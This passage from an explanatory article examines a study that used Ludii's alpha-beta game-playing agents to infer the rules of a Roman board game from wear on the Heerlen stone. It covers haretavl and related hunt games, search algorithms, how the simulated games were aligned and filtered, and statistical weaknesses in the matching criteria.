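     B-----E-----H
   / | \   |   / | \
  /  |   \ | /   |  \
 A---C-----F-----I---K
  \  |   / | \   |  /
   \ | /   |   \ | /
     D-----G-----J
```

Other Danish boards have 9, 12, 13, 21 or 29 points. On the island of Bornholm, people chalked the lines on a table and used nutshells as pieces.

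The rules are as follows:

1. One player has three dogs and the other has one hare. Some larger boards use four dogs.
2. The pieces either begin in fixed positions or enter during play. In the Funen version, the hare goes on first, and then moves each time a dog enters.
3. The players take turns moving one piece along a line to the next empty point. Nobody jumps or captures.
4. The hare can move in any direction. In some versions the dogs cannot move backwards.
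5. The dogs win when the hare cannot move. Where they cannot move backwards, the hare wins by getting past them.

The fourth rule, which lets the dogs move only forwards or sideways, prevents them from turning round to chase a hare that has slipped behind them. Without it, the hare can only delay defeat and may have no way of winning. Yet only two of Michaelsen's Nordic sources mention the restriction. The others may have left it out because everyone knew it, or people may have played without it.

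Some of the recorded versions are poor games. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Hund efter Hare (Vendsyssel)* describes three dogs and a hare on a row of linked diamonds, as remembered by a man born in 1898. The Swedish games researcher Mats Winther analysed this version by computer for Michaelsen and found that the dogs win trivially if they can move backwards, but that it is far too easy for the hare if they cannot. Michaelsen found that the dogs cannot catch the hare on the 13-point board from Funen that Kristiansen remembered.

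Winther, in *Hare games*, could not make the Funen board work either, and suggests that balance may not have mattered in what had become a children's game. Kristiansen may also have forgotten a rule or drawn the board wrongly. Recorded rules may therefore be incomplete or even unplayable.

Modern writers have filled the gaps in different ways. A game could go on for ever if the players kept repeating the same moves, so Winther makes the hare lose when a position occurs three times. The Dutch mathematician Fred Schuh, whose 1943 version Michaelsen summarises, gave the hare the win instead. Both rules are reasonable, but neither is much evidence of how Danish farmers played.

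### The hare game's relatives

The Italian gioco dell'orso, or bear game, deals with the imbalance more neatly. Three hunters pursue a bear under much the same rules as haretavl. After one round the players swap roles, and whoever survived longer as the bear wins, so the game works even though good hunters always catch the bear. In *Bear games*, Winther proposes instead that the bear wins if it is still free at move 40, but this is a modern suggestion about how people may have played.

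The bear game has a much larger board than the Heerlen stone. Michaelsen puts it in a group of central and southern European games with 21 to 41 points, usually arranged around a central circle with semicircles at the edge. The limit of 20 playing sites would have excluded boards of this size, so the researchers had to add such games separately.

The same group includes the Greek to kinégi tou lagoú, "the hunt of the hare". Three children play it, one as the hare, one as the hunter and one as the hunter's two dogs. The hare starts in the middle with enemies on three of the four neighbouring points, so its first move must be to the fourth. La liebre perseguida, "the pursued hare", comes from a Spanish collection of school games published in 1901–1904. Crist and colleagues treat it as another hunt in which the larger side wins by blocking the smaller.

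Jänes soppi, from Estonia, is the exception because its sides are equal. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Jänes Soppi (Symmetrical)* describes a version recorded in 1973, with three notched sticks for hares and three sharp ones for hounds. The players take turns placing their sticks, then move them to neighbouring empty points, each trying to block the other. Because the game combines blocking with equal sides, including it makes it possible to tell whether uneven movement comes from the aim of the game or from one side having more pieces.

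### Six boards and 130 configurations

The researchers then had to fit these rules to lines that do not meet neatly. The simplest reading gives ten points where a piece could stand. Counting the three possible junctions at each end of the middle line separately raises the total to 14, and the lines that run outside the rectangle may add more. The six boards reflect such choices.

Crist and colleagues consider board 6, which has a single point at each end of the middle line, the most likely reading. A Roman gaming piece placed there would have covered all three possible points at once, and players would have argued about which one it was on. The researchers still tested all six boards because they could not rule the others out.

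Haretavl, usually played with three dogs against one hare, provided most of the options. The candidate rules also included two against one, three against two and four against two. Pieces could enter during play or start on the board in symmetrical positions. The paper illustrates 18 starting arrangements, two of which fit every board, while the rest fit only one or two. In what the paper calls "switch" rulesets, the other side moves first.

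Four piece counts, two choices of first player and two ways of starting would give 96 combinations on six boards, even with only one fixed starting position for each count. The researchers instead chose piece counts and positions to suit the size and symmetry of each board, and ended up with 112 haretavl configurations. The other 18 configurations, an average of three per board, covered all the other games, including the three-in-a-row games.

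Many of the 112 configurations are the researchers' own variations rather than recorded games. The most important departure from the historical evidence is the second hare. According to Michaelsen, the defining feature of these unequal blocking games is a single piece against three to five pursuers. Hunts with two defenders did exist, such as Henri Issanchou's fox game of 1879, but his game came from a siege game with captures and had 20 hens on the other side.

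With a second hare, the dogs have to immobilise both hares at the same time, which is probably why the researchers also tried four dogs. Adding a piece is a natural change for players to make, and somebody in Roman Heerlen may well have done it. However, all nine configurations that matched the wear have two hares, so none of them is a game that Michaelsen found in the historical record.

### Were the rules really medieval?

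According to the paper, people documented the borrowed rules in the 19th or 20th century, mainly in Scandinavia, but public accounts make them sound older. Soemers, quoted by Smithsonian magazine, said that the team trained Ludii on about a hundred "medieval or older games" from the same cultural area as the stone. In its statement, Antiquity calls them ancient board games and gives haretavl and gioco dell'orso as examples.

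The confusion may come from how the database dates games. Its compilers assign a game to a period using the dates of all its evidence, and archaeologists have found medieval boards that look like haretavl boards. A game can therefore count as medieval even though its earliest full rules are modern. The oldest certain reference to haretavl in Danish, in a dictionary volume of 1802, describes it only as a game in which one player has a single piece and the other has several to trap it. Michaelsen's fuller descriptions date from the 1850s onwards, nearly 1,400 years after Roman rule ended at Coriovallum.

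"Trained" is also misleading, since the researchers chose the rules and varied them, and Ludii did not learn a general style of play from old games. "About a hundred" games probably refers to the configurations, most of which were versions of one game.

### The case for borrowing, and its limits

Borrowing rules from later games is still a sensible way to start, because simple games can last a very long time, as three men's morris did, and their rules can go unrecorded for most of that time. Haretavl shows how easily this happens. The mathematician Édouard Lucas published the 11-point game in Paris in 1887 and reported that a retired French officer had invented it. But a Danish children's book had printed the same board in 1853, and Michaelsen concludes that the supposed inventor must have known the older game.

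The method also does not require haretavl to descend from a Roman game. In the database paper, Crist and colleagues point out that people in different places can invent the same simple rules independently. The simulations need only a reasonable model of how pieces move when one side tries to trap the other. Modern rules can provide one, much as a modern replica can show how an ancient tool works. Using recorded games gives the researchers less freedom to invent rules that fit the wear, although the second hare shows that they still had some.

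The weaker point is that the named candidates include no race or capture games. A race game would need an agreed route through the pattern, and none is obvious. Capture games are harder to dismiss. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Cercar La Liebre* describes a hare hunt whose rules appear in the 13th-century games book of Alfonso X of Castile. The hunters try to corner the hare, but it can capture them by jumping over them, and it wins by reducing them to nine.

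The full game would not fit on board 6, because it needs at least 11 pieces, including ten hunters, and the board has only ten points. A smaller version with a few hunters and a hare that can jump might fit. That would be no greater a departure from the recorded rules than adding a second hare to haretavl. Jumps would change which lines the pieces used, so the results for haretavl cannot be applied to this game.

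Limiting the search to Europe is another questionable choice, because the Roman Empire also included North Africa and western Asia. When the same research group studied latrunculi, it used kharbaga and seega, two North African games, as models. Small-board games from those regions would have been reasonable candidates here too, especially since Coriovallum was on two major roads.

Even within Europe, the choice of games depends on who happened to collect them. According to the database paper, coverage is good where scholars published in western European languages or where one researcher took a particular interest, and poor in eastern Europe. Haretavl is well represented largely because Michaelsen searched for it. None of the blocking games that the paper lists as sources for its rules comes from the Low Countries or Germany, the areas closest to Heerlen. Michaelsen thinks people in the north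 German trading towns probably knew haretavl, since German settlers seem to have owned a medieval board from Riga.

The candidates exclude games with no recorded relatives because nobody knows their rules. The researchers could have invented rules and tested those too, but they would have had no historical grounds for preferring one set to another. Their comparison can therefore favour blocking games over three-in-a-row games, but it cannot show that a blocking game fits the stone better than a capture game or an unrecorded local game.

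## The simulated play: how the software chose its moves

To find which lines the pieces would travel along most often in each of the 130 configurations, Crist and colleagues had Ludii play both sides and kept count. The two players were copies of a program that looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the one with the best outcome that the opponent cannot prevent. Computer scientists were already analysing this method, called alpha-beta search, in 1975. Semafor and other outlets call the players "AI agents", but this kind of program is much older and simpler than the language models carrying out tasks on a computer that the phrase usually suggests in 2026.

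In Ludii, an agent is any code that takes a position and a time limit and returns a move. The example in Ludii's *Basic API for AI Development* picks a legal move at random. An alpha-beta agent computes more before each move, but like the random agent, it can play without examples of earlier games. It needs only the rules and a rough formula for judging positions.

### Was Ludii "trained"?

Soemers told Maastricht University that the team "trained" Ludii on old games, and that Ludii then produced dozens of rulesets, played them and picked out a few that people would enjoy. His description sounds like a system that studied examples and invented similar games.

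The researchers put the rulesets together themselves, then selected configurations by comparing the simulated play with the wear on the stone. The paper's main text reports no measure of enjoyment.

Press coverage exaggerated the research. According to a caption in Popular Science, a custom AI program analysed around 100 known Roman board games, but nobody knows the rules of that many.

Ludii's developers have used learning to tune the formulas for judging positions in many of the built-in games, by having agents play them repeatedly. This training can improve an agent's play under existing rules, but it does not produce new rules.

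### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose you can move left or right, and your opponent then has two replies to each. The numbers are scores for the four positions that could result, and higher is better for you.

```
You:              left            right
                 /    \          /     \
Opponent:       a      b        c       d
Score:          3      6        2       9
```

Left is the better move on the diagram, because the lowest score your opponent can leave you with is 3. Moving right could lead to the best position, with a score of 9, but your opponent would answer with c, leaving you with 2.

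This reasoning is called minimax, because you take the maximum of the minimums. For any position *s*, with *s′* standing for each position one move later, the value is

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{score}(s) & \text{if the game or the search ends at } s\\ \max V(s') & \text{if it is your turn}\\ \min V(s') & \text{if it is your opponent's turn}\end{cases}$$

Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. After examining the left side, it has found that you can guarantee a score of 3. It then looks at c and finds a 2. Your opponent can now hold you to 2 or less on the right, whatever d is worth. That is less than the 3 on the left, so the search skips d.

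Alpha-beta search is named after two limits it updates as it runs. Alpha is the score you can already guarantee, and beta is the score your opponent can already hold you to. The search skips a branch when alpha ≥ beta (University of Alberta lecture slides, 2014). In the example, alpha is 3 and beta falls to 2 after c.

How much alpha-beta pruning saves depends on luck and on the order in which the search tries moves. According to *Alpha Beta*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, a well-written program can cut the number of positions it examines to about the square root of the minimax total. If the search always tries the worst moves first, pruning saves nothing.

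On board 6, which has ten points joined by 15 line segments, a side with four pieces averages about five legal moves and a side with two averages about three. There are therefore about 760,000 possible sequences of ten moves, five by each side. Alpha-beta search would need to examine roughly a thousand of them if it tried moves in the ideal order.

*Ludii User Guide* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) explains that Ludii's agent first searches one move deep, then starts again at two, then three, until time runs out. Before each new search, it improves the order in which it examines its available moves by sorting them by their scores in the previous search. Replying to Tester001 (2023) in the Ludii forum thread *move selection in Alpha-Beta search*, Soemers added that the agent plays the best move from the deepest search it has finished. Extra time therefore makes no difference unless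 it is enough to complete another level.

### The search in a small hunt

The five-point hunt shows how this works in a blocking game. The hare has just moved to A, the dogs stand on B and C, and it is the dogs' turn.

```
hare A         D
     | \     / |
     |    E    |
     | /     \ |
 dog B ------- C dog
```

The dogs have three legal moves:

| Dogs' move | Hare's only reply | Moves needed to trap the hare, counting both sides |
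|---|---|---|
| C to E | None | 1 |
| C to D | A to E | 5 |
| B to E | A to B | 7 |

Moving a dog from C to E wins at once. If the dog moves from C to D instead, the hare must go to E, and the dog can return to C. The hare then has to step to A or D, where the dogs can trap it. The dogs can also win after moving from B to E, but that takes even longer.

A search that looked seven moves ahead and scored only wins and losses would rate all three moves equally. Ludii's agent finds the trap at a depth of one. According to the user guide, it plays a winning move as soon as it has proved one, so it would choose C to E.

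The choice between winning moves matters for studying wear, because two players who always win could still wear a board in different places. The quick win moves one dog along one line, while the slow win that starts with B to E sends pieces along AB and BE at least twice each.

The software also needs a rule for choosing a move when every move loses. If the hare is still on E and has to move, a search two moves deep shows that both A and D lose. According to the user guide, an agent in this situation falls back on the move that scored best in the previous, shallower search. In practice this move delays the defeat, since the shallower search had not yet found a loss there. In some recorded hunts the hare's position is lost from the start, as Winther found for one Danish version. In such games, this fallback could determine many of the hare's moves.

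### Judging an unfinished game

Most searches stop before anybody has won. The program then needs an evaluation function, a formula that gives an unfinished position a score. Browne, Piette and colleagues (2023), in *Ludii General Game System for Modeling, Analyzing, and Designing Board Games*, list typical ingredients, such as the number of pieces each player has and how close those pieces are to the centre, sides or corners. Ludii adds these up as

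$$E(s)=\sum_i w_i\,h_i(s),$$

where each *h* measures one feature of the position and each *w* is its weight. *Automatic Generation of Board Game Manuals* (2021) explains that a designer can set the weights by hand or let Ludii learn them.

One obvious feature to score in a blocking game is mobility, the number of legal moves a player has. Suppose a search of the five-point hunt stops after the hare's reply and scores the position by subtracting the hare's mobility from the dogs'. If the dogs move B to E and the hare replies A to B, the dogs have three moves and the hare has one, so the score is 2. If the dogs move C to D and the hare replies A to E, the dogs have three and the hare has two, so the score is 1. Like any evaluation function, this formula is only an informed guess, and here it scores B to E higher although C to D wins two moves sooner.

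The paper does not name the function that its agents used. When Michael (2021) asked on the Ludii forum how to make an agent value corners, Soemers explained that alpha-beta uses whatever features are listed in the game's description file. The developers also keep separate settings files for the built-in games. The Heerlen agents may therefore have used settings tuned for haretavl, or a general default for the new boards. The 9 GB dataset from Crist and colleagues includes the software needed to repeat the study, so it should be possible to find out which settings they used.

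In *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021) compared Ludii's features across 695 games, using alpha-beta agents that looked only two moves ahead. Agents that counted pieces won 62% of games on average and those that used mobility won 58%, compared with 49% for agents using a dummy function that always returned zero. The researchers suggested both features as defaults for unfamiliar games. Mobility would suit a hunt without captures well, but counting pieces is no help there because the totals never change.

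A badly chosen feature could create or hide a match with the stone's wear for reasons unrelated to the rules of the game. An agent that gets points for standing near a corner will tend to move there under almost any rules, and one that gets points for the centre will tend to stay near the middle line, which has very little wear on the stone.

This risk shrinks as the search gets closer to the end of the game, and these games are small. Four pieces against two on ten points can be arranged in only 3,150 ways, or 6,300 positions once you include whose turn it is. Even a board with 14 points has only about 90,000 positions. A computer could work out the correct result for every one of them without an evaluation function. The paper's main text does not report such an exact solution, although it would be a useful check on the agents.

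### Why not use random games?

Ludii's other standard method is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations. According to *Optimised Playout Implementations for the Ludii General Game System* (2021), in each playout the program lists the legal moves, usually picks one at random, makes it, and repeats this until the game ends or reaches a limit.

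UCT does not divide its playouts equally. At each step near the start of a continuation, it picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

where *x̄* is the move's average result so far, *n* is how often the program has tried it, and *N* is how often it has tried all the moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that it has rarely tried. When time runs out, the agent plays the move it has tried most.

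UCT is attractive because it does not need an evaluation function, but its random playouts often miss winning replies. When the hare steps to A in the five-point hunt, only one of the dogs' three replies wins immediately, and a random playout will miss it two times out of three. UCT corrects this error as it gathers more results, but with a limited number of playouts it can choose a move that lets the opponent force a quick win, which alpha-beta would avoid.

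Crist and colleagues chose alpha-beta because it tends to play better in small, simple games and is less likely to make unrealistic blunders. Chess, another game full of short traps, provides similar evidence. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports a test in which UCT used a chess program's evaluation function instead of random playouts. Even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a minimax search two levels deep.

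Programmers disagree about which method is better in general. In *Choice of AI*, a forum thread started by ddyer0 (2020), one developer reports that simple random-sampling programs almost always crush simple alpha-beta programs. Soemers replies that alpha-beta did better in a decent number of Ludii's test matches. For games that consist mainly of trapping the opponent, the researchers' choice seems right if the aim is strong play.

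### 1,000 games per configuration

The agents played 1,000 games under each configuration, 130,000 in total, with one second of processing time per move. A single processor would have needed about a month if the games averaged 20 moves and every move took the full second. The researchers used Dutch national computing facilities.

A time limit is convenient, but it makes an agent's strength depend on the computer. A faster machine may complete another level of search in the same second and choose a different move. Results from a fixed search depth would be easier to reproduce.

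To count the moves, the researchers numbered every line segment on each board and used Ludii's complete list of moves from each finished game. If the hare moves from E to A and the dog from C to E, lines EA and CE each gain one use. Adding these counts across all games gives the edge use of the configuration.

A plain count is a sensible stand-in for wear, because a piece that slides along a line passes over each point on it once, however long the line is. The count leaves out some contact with the stone, such as when a piece enters from off the board and touches the surface without travelling along a line.

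Long games also contribute more moves than short ones, as they would on a real board. This could distort the totals if the smaller side can avoid capture indefinitely, because the agents might move back and forth along the same few lines. The paper's main text does not describe how the simulations ended such games. A limit of 50 moves could produce quite different totals from a limit of 1,000.

### Ties, and how the games came to differ

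Two identical agents with the same rules and starting position could easily play the same game 1,000 times. A fixed way of breaking ties could be an even worse problem. If the program listed moves from left to right and always took the first of several equal ones, it would use the left side of the board more for reasons unrelated to the game.

Ludii's standard agent avoids this. Soemers and colleagues state that it shuffles its legal moves before the first search, so it breaks ties at random. Their guide describes a 2022 version of Ludii, not the Heerlen study itself, but the study's paper mentions no change to the agent.

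The choice between equally good moves is not entirely random. The agent re-sorts its moves after each level of search, so a move that looked better at a shallower depth may stay ahead of one that a deeper search rates equally. Alpha-beta also skips branches, so it sometimes has only an upper or lower limit for a position's value, as Soemers notes in a reply to fuerchter (2022), *"Show AI Distribution" circles don't align with Alpha-Beta's moves*. The agent may therefore never detect that two moves are equally good.

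With shuffling, the software should still choose mirror-image moves about equally often over many games. If a hare can escape equally well to the left or the right, it will go each way about half the time. Human players may favour one side, so the researchers flipped or rotated the simulated games before comparing them with the stone.

Random tie-breaking also limits what 1,000 games can show. If one move is clearly best at nearly every turn, many of the games will be almost identical. Playing 1,000 games gives a more precise average of edge use for these particular agents, but not the variety of 1,000 games between different people.

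### Do people play like this?

The comparison with the stone works only if the agents moved their pieces roughly where people would have. Crist and colleagues acknowledge that game-playing agents aim for the best possible play, while people also play for fun and respond to pressures from outside the game. They argue that people get closer to the best play when a game is short and simple, so the gap between agents and people should be smaller here than in a larger game.

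That is reasonable as far as skill goes, since somebody who has spent a few evenings on a ten-point board will probably avoid most of the obvious traps. But perfect play often leaves several moves to choose from, as all three of the dogs' moves in the five-point hunt show. An agent chooses among them by search depth or a shuffled list, while a person may repeat whatever worked last time. Flipping the board can correct for a habit of playing on the right, but not for a preference between two good moves that are not mirror images.

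The wear itself also counts somewhat against this answer. People tend to lose interest in a game once they have mastered it, which is why few adults play tic-tac-toe. If play wore down the stone, people must have played a great many games on it. Perhaps the players never mastered the game, or new learners kept taking it up. In either case, much of the wear would come from imperfect play.

Ludii developer Cameron Browne raised this concern too. In the *Choice of AI* thread, he warned that expert or superhuman agents could skew automated measurements of a game, so that the results no longer reflected an average player's experience. He wrote that the built-in agents were meant to play at an "average human" level, which he defined as winning about half their games against the better half of players. Some agents might need to be weaker to achieve this.

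*Agents for fast game length estimates* (Barbero, 2021), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Browne, shows that the choice of agent can change a measurement considerably. Barbero had several agents play nine well-known games, 100 times each, and compared the average game length with published figures. With UCT, games of English draughts lasted more than twice as long as expected. In nine men's morris, alpha-beta's estimate was much worse when it looked three moves ahead than when it looked two ahead. These results concern game length, not edge use, but they are a reason not to assume that deeper search always looks more like human play.

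The most direct check would be to have volunteers play a selection of the 130 configurations, including some that did not match the wear, while a camera or the software recorded every move. Ludii already runs in a web browser, so the volunteers would not need to be in one place. Both beginners and practised players should take part, since nobody knows how skilled the people at Coriovallum were. If the volunteers' edge use resembled that of the agents, that would be evidence for the main assumption.

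An easier test would be to repeat the simulations with different evaluation functions and with weaker agents, such as ones that look only one, two or three moves ahead. If the same nine configurations still matched the stone, the agents' exact level of skill would hardly matter. But the case for a blocking game would be much weaker if three-in-a-row games began to match when the players made more mistakes. The main text gives results only for alpha-beta agents with one second per move.

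## Matching the simulated moves to the wear

The simulations counted how often pieces moved along each line in each of the 130 configurations. To find the configurations that best matched the stone, the researchers compared these counts with the smoothing beside the grooves, above all along one diagonal. Scientific American and the Hungarian news site Qubit, in *AI segítséggel derült fény egy ókori táblajáték szabályaira* (2026), describe a comparison with the grooves themselves, but those were cut with a tool, not worn by play.

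The researchers first flipped or rotated the records of individual games so that the heavily used lines coincided. They then kept only the configurations in which some diagonal had at least twice the average use. Finally, they inspected each remaining configuration against six criteria.

### Lining up the games

Board 6, the simplest reading of the lines, looks the same if you flip it left to right, flip it top to bottom or rotate it 180 degrees. A game that ends in the bottom-right corner therefore has three mirrored or rotated versions that end in the other corners. The four games are strategically the same, but their moves follow different lines.

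Random tie-breaking spreads the agents' games about equally over all four versions, but people may have favoured one. Crist and colleagues cite research on chess players, who tend to prefer familiar positions and sequences of moves to their mirror images. They add that a right-handed player may favour the right side of the board, and that where the players sit also matters. Etiquette could have a similar effect. In a talk summarised in *Report on the 2nd Digital Ludeme Project Workshop* (Browne, Piette and colleagues, 2022), Crist said that etiquette guides how people play where the rules leave a choice, and that software agents play differently.

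Three invented games show what lining up does. The numbers are moves along the four diagonals only.

| Invented game | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Game 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Game 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Plain total** | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total after lining up** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

Game 2 is game 1 rotated 180 degrees, and game 3 is game 1 flipped from left to right. No diagonal stands out when the moves are added up as played, but two-thirds of them are on the lower-right diagonal once games 2 and 3 are aligned with game 1.

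Real games are not exact copies of each other, so the researchers looked for the arrangement that made the 1,000 records of each configuration as similar as possible. With four versions of every game, the number of arrangements has more than 600 digits, so they used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step and does not revise earlier choices. A simple version would start with one game, try the next in all four positions, keep the position closest to the total so far, and repeat this for the remaining games. The result is usually good but may not be the best possible.

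The agents played without human biases, and the researchers rearranged the finished records. The Past's *Science Notes* incorrectly states that the researchers introduced these biases into the simulations.

Players can give a stone a half turn on a table, but they cannot flip it into its mirror image, so only their habits could favour one mirror-image line over another. Lining up also assumes that those habits were very steady. The stone is light enough to move easily, so players could have put it down a different way round each time or swapped ends after every round. Either practice would have spread the wear over opposite corners. The wear on one diagonal is easier to explain if the stone was fixed in a table, which is possible but unproven.

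### Can lining up create a worn diagonal?

The procedure must create some of the asymmetry that the researchers were looking for, because it turns every game so that its busiest part is at the bottom right.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. In a thread de Groot started about the research on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, a user called Ajedrecista had Ludii's web version play itself 20 times, with four pieces against two on the ten-point board. The games averaged about 25 moves. Four of the board's 15 lines are diagonals, so if pieces used all the lines equally, about seven of those moves would be on diagonals, or 1.75 on each.

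Luck would make one diagonal busier than the others in almost every game. If seven moves are spread at random over four diagonals, the busiest gets about 3.2 of them on average. If every game were lined up by its busiest diagonal, that line would therefore get 1.8 times the average use, even though the pieces had no preference. With only four diagonal moves per game, the figure would be 2.1 times, enough to pass the researchers' filter.

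This is the worst case, because the researchers matched the whole pattern of each game, not just its busiest diagonal, and longer games leave less room for luck. Even so, lining up the patterns makes "twice the average" a much less demanding threshold.

Crist and colleagues answer this well by noting that eight of the nine matching configurations also met the criteria without any flipping or turning.

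But that reply leaves it unclear how the plain totals singled out one diagonal. In the four-against-two version on Ludii's website, the four dogs start along one side of the rectangle and the two hares start at the corners of the opposite side. This position looks the same when you flip the board from top to bottom. If the agents have no preference between mirror-image moves, the upper and lower diagonals on each side should get almost equal use over 1,000 games, yet the stone has one conspicuously smooth diagonal.

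Some of the matching games may have started from less symmetrical positions, or two diagonals may have been nearly tied, with the right one slightly ahead. Or the agents may have favoured one side because of the order in which the program examined its moves. If so, the eight untransformed matches would be weaker support than they seem, because they would come from an accident of programming rather than an effect of lining up. The paper's main text does not discuss this possibility. Running the same games on a mirror-image copy of the board would be an easy way to check it.

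### The filter and the six criteria

The filter compares the use of each diagonal with the mean use of all lines on the board. On board 6, which has 15 lines, a diagonal passes if it carries at least 13.3% of all moves. On a 14-point version with 19 lines, the threshold is only 10.5%.

A configuration that passed then had to meet these criteria:

1. One diagonal is among the most-used lines.
2. Its position corresponds to that of the smooth diagonal on the stone.
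3. Only the bottom and side lines next to the diagonal have more use than the diagonal itself. The three lines are too close together on the stone for anyone to tell their wear apart.
4. The centre line has no more than the mean use, because the stone has very little wear there.
5. Pieces use most of the board. Up to a third of the lines may go unused.
6. The lines at the corner on the opposite side may also have heavy use, because the microscope revealed some wear in that area.

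The following counts are invented, for 1,000 games on board 6 after lining up. They total 15,000 moves, a mean of 1,000 per line.

| Line | Invented uses |
|---|---|
| Top, left half | 500 |
| Top, right half | 600 |
| Left side, upper part | 600 |
| Left side, middle part | 700 |
| Left side, lower part | 1,300 |
| Right side, upper part | 700 |
| Right side, middle part | 900 |
| Right side, lower part | 2,400 |
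| Bottom, left half | 1,400 |
| Bottom, right half | 2,000 |
| Upper-left diagonal | 300 |
| Upper-right diagonal | 500 |
| Lower-left diagonal | 400 |
| Lower-right diagonal | 2,200 |
| Centre line | 500 |

The lower-right diagonal has 2.2 times the mean use, so the configuration passes the filter. The diagonal is in the right place, and only the part of the right side next to it is used more. The centre line has half the mean use, and no line is unused. The bottom-left corner is fairly busy, but the last criterion allows this, so the configuration would count as a match.

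If just 250 uses were moved from the diagonal to the top of the board, the diagonal would fall to 1.95 times the mean. The configuration would then be excluded before anyone had looked at it, although it would leave practically the same wear on a real stone.

The list is also less strict than its length suggests. Any diagonal that meets the third criterion has at most two lines ahead of it, so it is automatically among the most-used lines and meets the first. On board 6 the second criterion excludes nothing, because a flip or a turn can bring any of the four diagonals to the bottom right. The sixth allows use in the opposite corner but doesn't require it, so a game that left that corner untouched could still pass. That is a little odd, because if play also caused the wear there, a good match should include some use of that corner.

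The requirement that pieces use most of the board rests partly on an assumption about players. It seems reasonable, since few people would cut lines into stone and then ignore them. But at the 2022 workshop, the games scholar Ulrich Schädler warned about assuming what ancient players valued in a game.

### Nine matches

All nine configurations that met the criteria are blocking games. Seven have four pieces against two, with the pieces on the board at the start. The other two have three against two, and in one of these the pieces begin off the board. Crist told Science News that the team also tried two against two, which evidently did not fit. The standard form of haretavl, with three dogs and one hare, did not fit either.

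All six boards produced at least one match. Board 6 produced three, all four-against-two games. Of the other five boards, one produced two matches and the rest produced one each. The match that depended on lining up was a four-against-two game on one of these five boards, so without that step one reading of the lines may have no match.

Crist and colleagues favour board 6 partly because of these results. It had the most matches, and it was the only board on which every configuration that passed the filter, three in all, also met the criteria. Their other reasons are the size of Roman counters and the possibility that the lines outside the rectangle are mistakes.

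The physical reasons for favouring board 6 are stronger than the number of matches it received. If nine matches were distributed at random among six equally likely boards, board 6 would get three or more about 18% of the time. The researchers did not test every board equally, and the main text does not give the number of configurations for each. They say the results cannot rule out the other boards.

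### How surprising is it that all nine are blocking games?

With 112 haretavl variants among the 130 configurations, blocking games had a head start. To see how large it was, suppose you wrote all 130 on slips of paper and drew nine from a hat. The chance that all nine would be haretavl variants is

$$\frac{112}{130}\times\frac{111}{129}\times\cdots\times\frac{104}{122}\approx 0.25.$$

This calculation uses the paper's totals but does not appear in the paper. The chance of drawing nine blocking games of any kind is higher, because some of the other 18 configurations were also blocking games, such as those based on the Italian bear game. If half of the 18 were, the chance would be 51%. Half is a guess, because the main text does not break down the 18, but counting the blocking games in Crist and colleagues' open dataset would give an exact figure.

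About 8% of the haretavl configurations matched the wear, while none of the 18 configurations of the other games did. At the same rate, those 18 would have produced only one or two matches, so getting none is not very surprising. Three-in-a-row games, the main alternative to a blocking game, made up only some of the 18. The researchers therefore tested too few of them to say with much confidence that they fit the wear worse.

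The nine matches are not independent either. Seven are closely related games that differ in details such as who moves first or where the hares begin. When one of these games produces wear on the right diagonal, the others are likely to do the same. If the nine matches count as about three independent results, a random draw would consist entirely of haretavl variants 64% of the time.

All nine matches have two hares. The main text does not say how many of the 112 candidates did, but if half of them did, nine random draws would all have two hares only about once in 3,000 tries. Even three draws would do so only 8% of the time. On that assumption, the results are better evidence for a second hare than for a blocking game as such. This is slightly awkward for the historical argument, because the researchers added the second hare themselves.

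### Why a blocking game might wear the corners

The shape of the board is a stronger argument for a blocking game. Each corner of board 6 has only two exits, one along the top or bottom and one along the side. The diagonal joins the two points those exits lead to. To shut a hare in the corner, the other side has to occupy both ends of the diagonal.

In the thread that de Groot started, Ajedrecista worked out by hand where four dogs can immobilise two hares. The hares can stand on 45 different pairs of points. The dogs can immobilise them on 24 of these pairs, and in 22 of those at least one hare is in a corner. The ends of the centre line are much safer for the hares because each has five exits.

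The dogs can also use the corner triangles to wait. Players may not pass, so a well-placed dog may have to give up its position. A dog can get from one end of a diagonal to the other in one move, or in two through the corner. By taking the longer route, the dogs can leave the hares to move at the wrong moment. This should concentrate play on the short lines around the corners, which roughly matches the smooth diagonal.

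A three-in-a-row game has no similar reason to end in a corner. But the argument would also apply to a single hare, and the single-hare configurations failed. And it applies equally to all four corners, so the players' habits are still needed to explain why one diagonal is so much smoother than the others.

### Criteria by eye and missing controls

The final selection involved judgement. The criteria do not define "high" use or "one of the most-used lines" in numbers, and the main text does not report whether a second person sorted the configurations independently. It also does not say when the team settled on the criteria, which matters because criteria written after seeing the results can fit those results too well, even unintentionally. The team had results early. At the 2022 workshop, Crist reported promising preliminary work on playable rules for the stone, and Ajedrecista found slides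 from that April with a list of candidate rulesets and plots of the findings.

A numerical comparison would avoid most of these problems. The depth map contains the height of the surface beside every line, so the researchers could have calculated the average lowering along each line and measured how closely it followed the edge use in each of the 130 configurations. This would rank the configurations and distinguish three-in-a-row games that narrowly failed to match the wear from those that were far from matching it. The calculation would have to allow for the unknown original height of the surface, but the allowance would be the same for every configuration.

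The study also lacks a control pattern, meaning a pattern of wear that the winning rules should fail to reproduce. Without running new simulations, the researchers could suppose that the smooth line was the centre line or the top edge, write equivalent criteria, and apply them to the same 130 sets of counts. If just as many blocking games matched, the procedure would be finding blocking games regardless of the wear. If hardly any matched, the nine real matches would be much stronger evidence.

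Another useful control would be a worn board for a game with known rules. Three men's morris is the natural choice because many Roman boards for it survive. If the method identified three-in-a-row rules from the wear on one of those boards, its result for the Heerlen stone would be more credible. The team does not report such a test in the main text, and it may be hard to find a board that people used for only one game.

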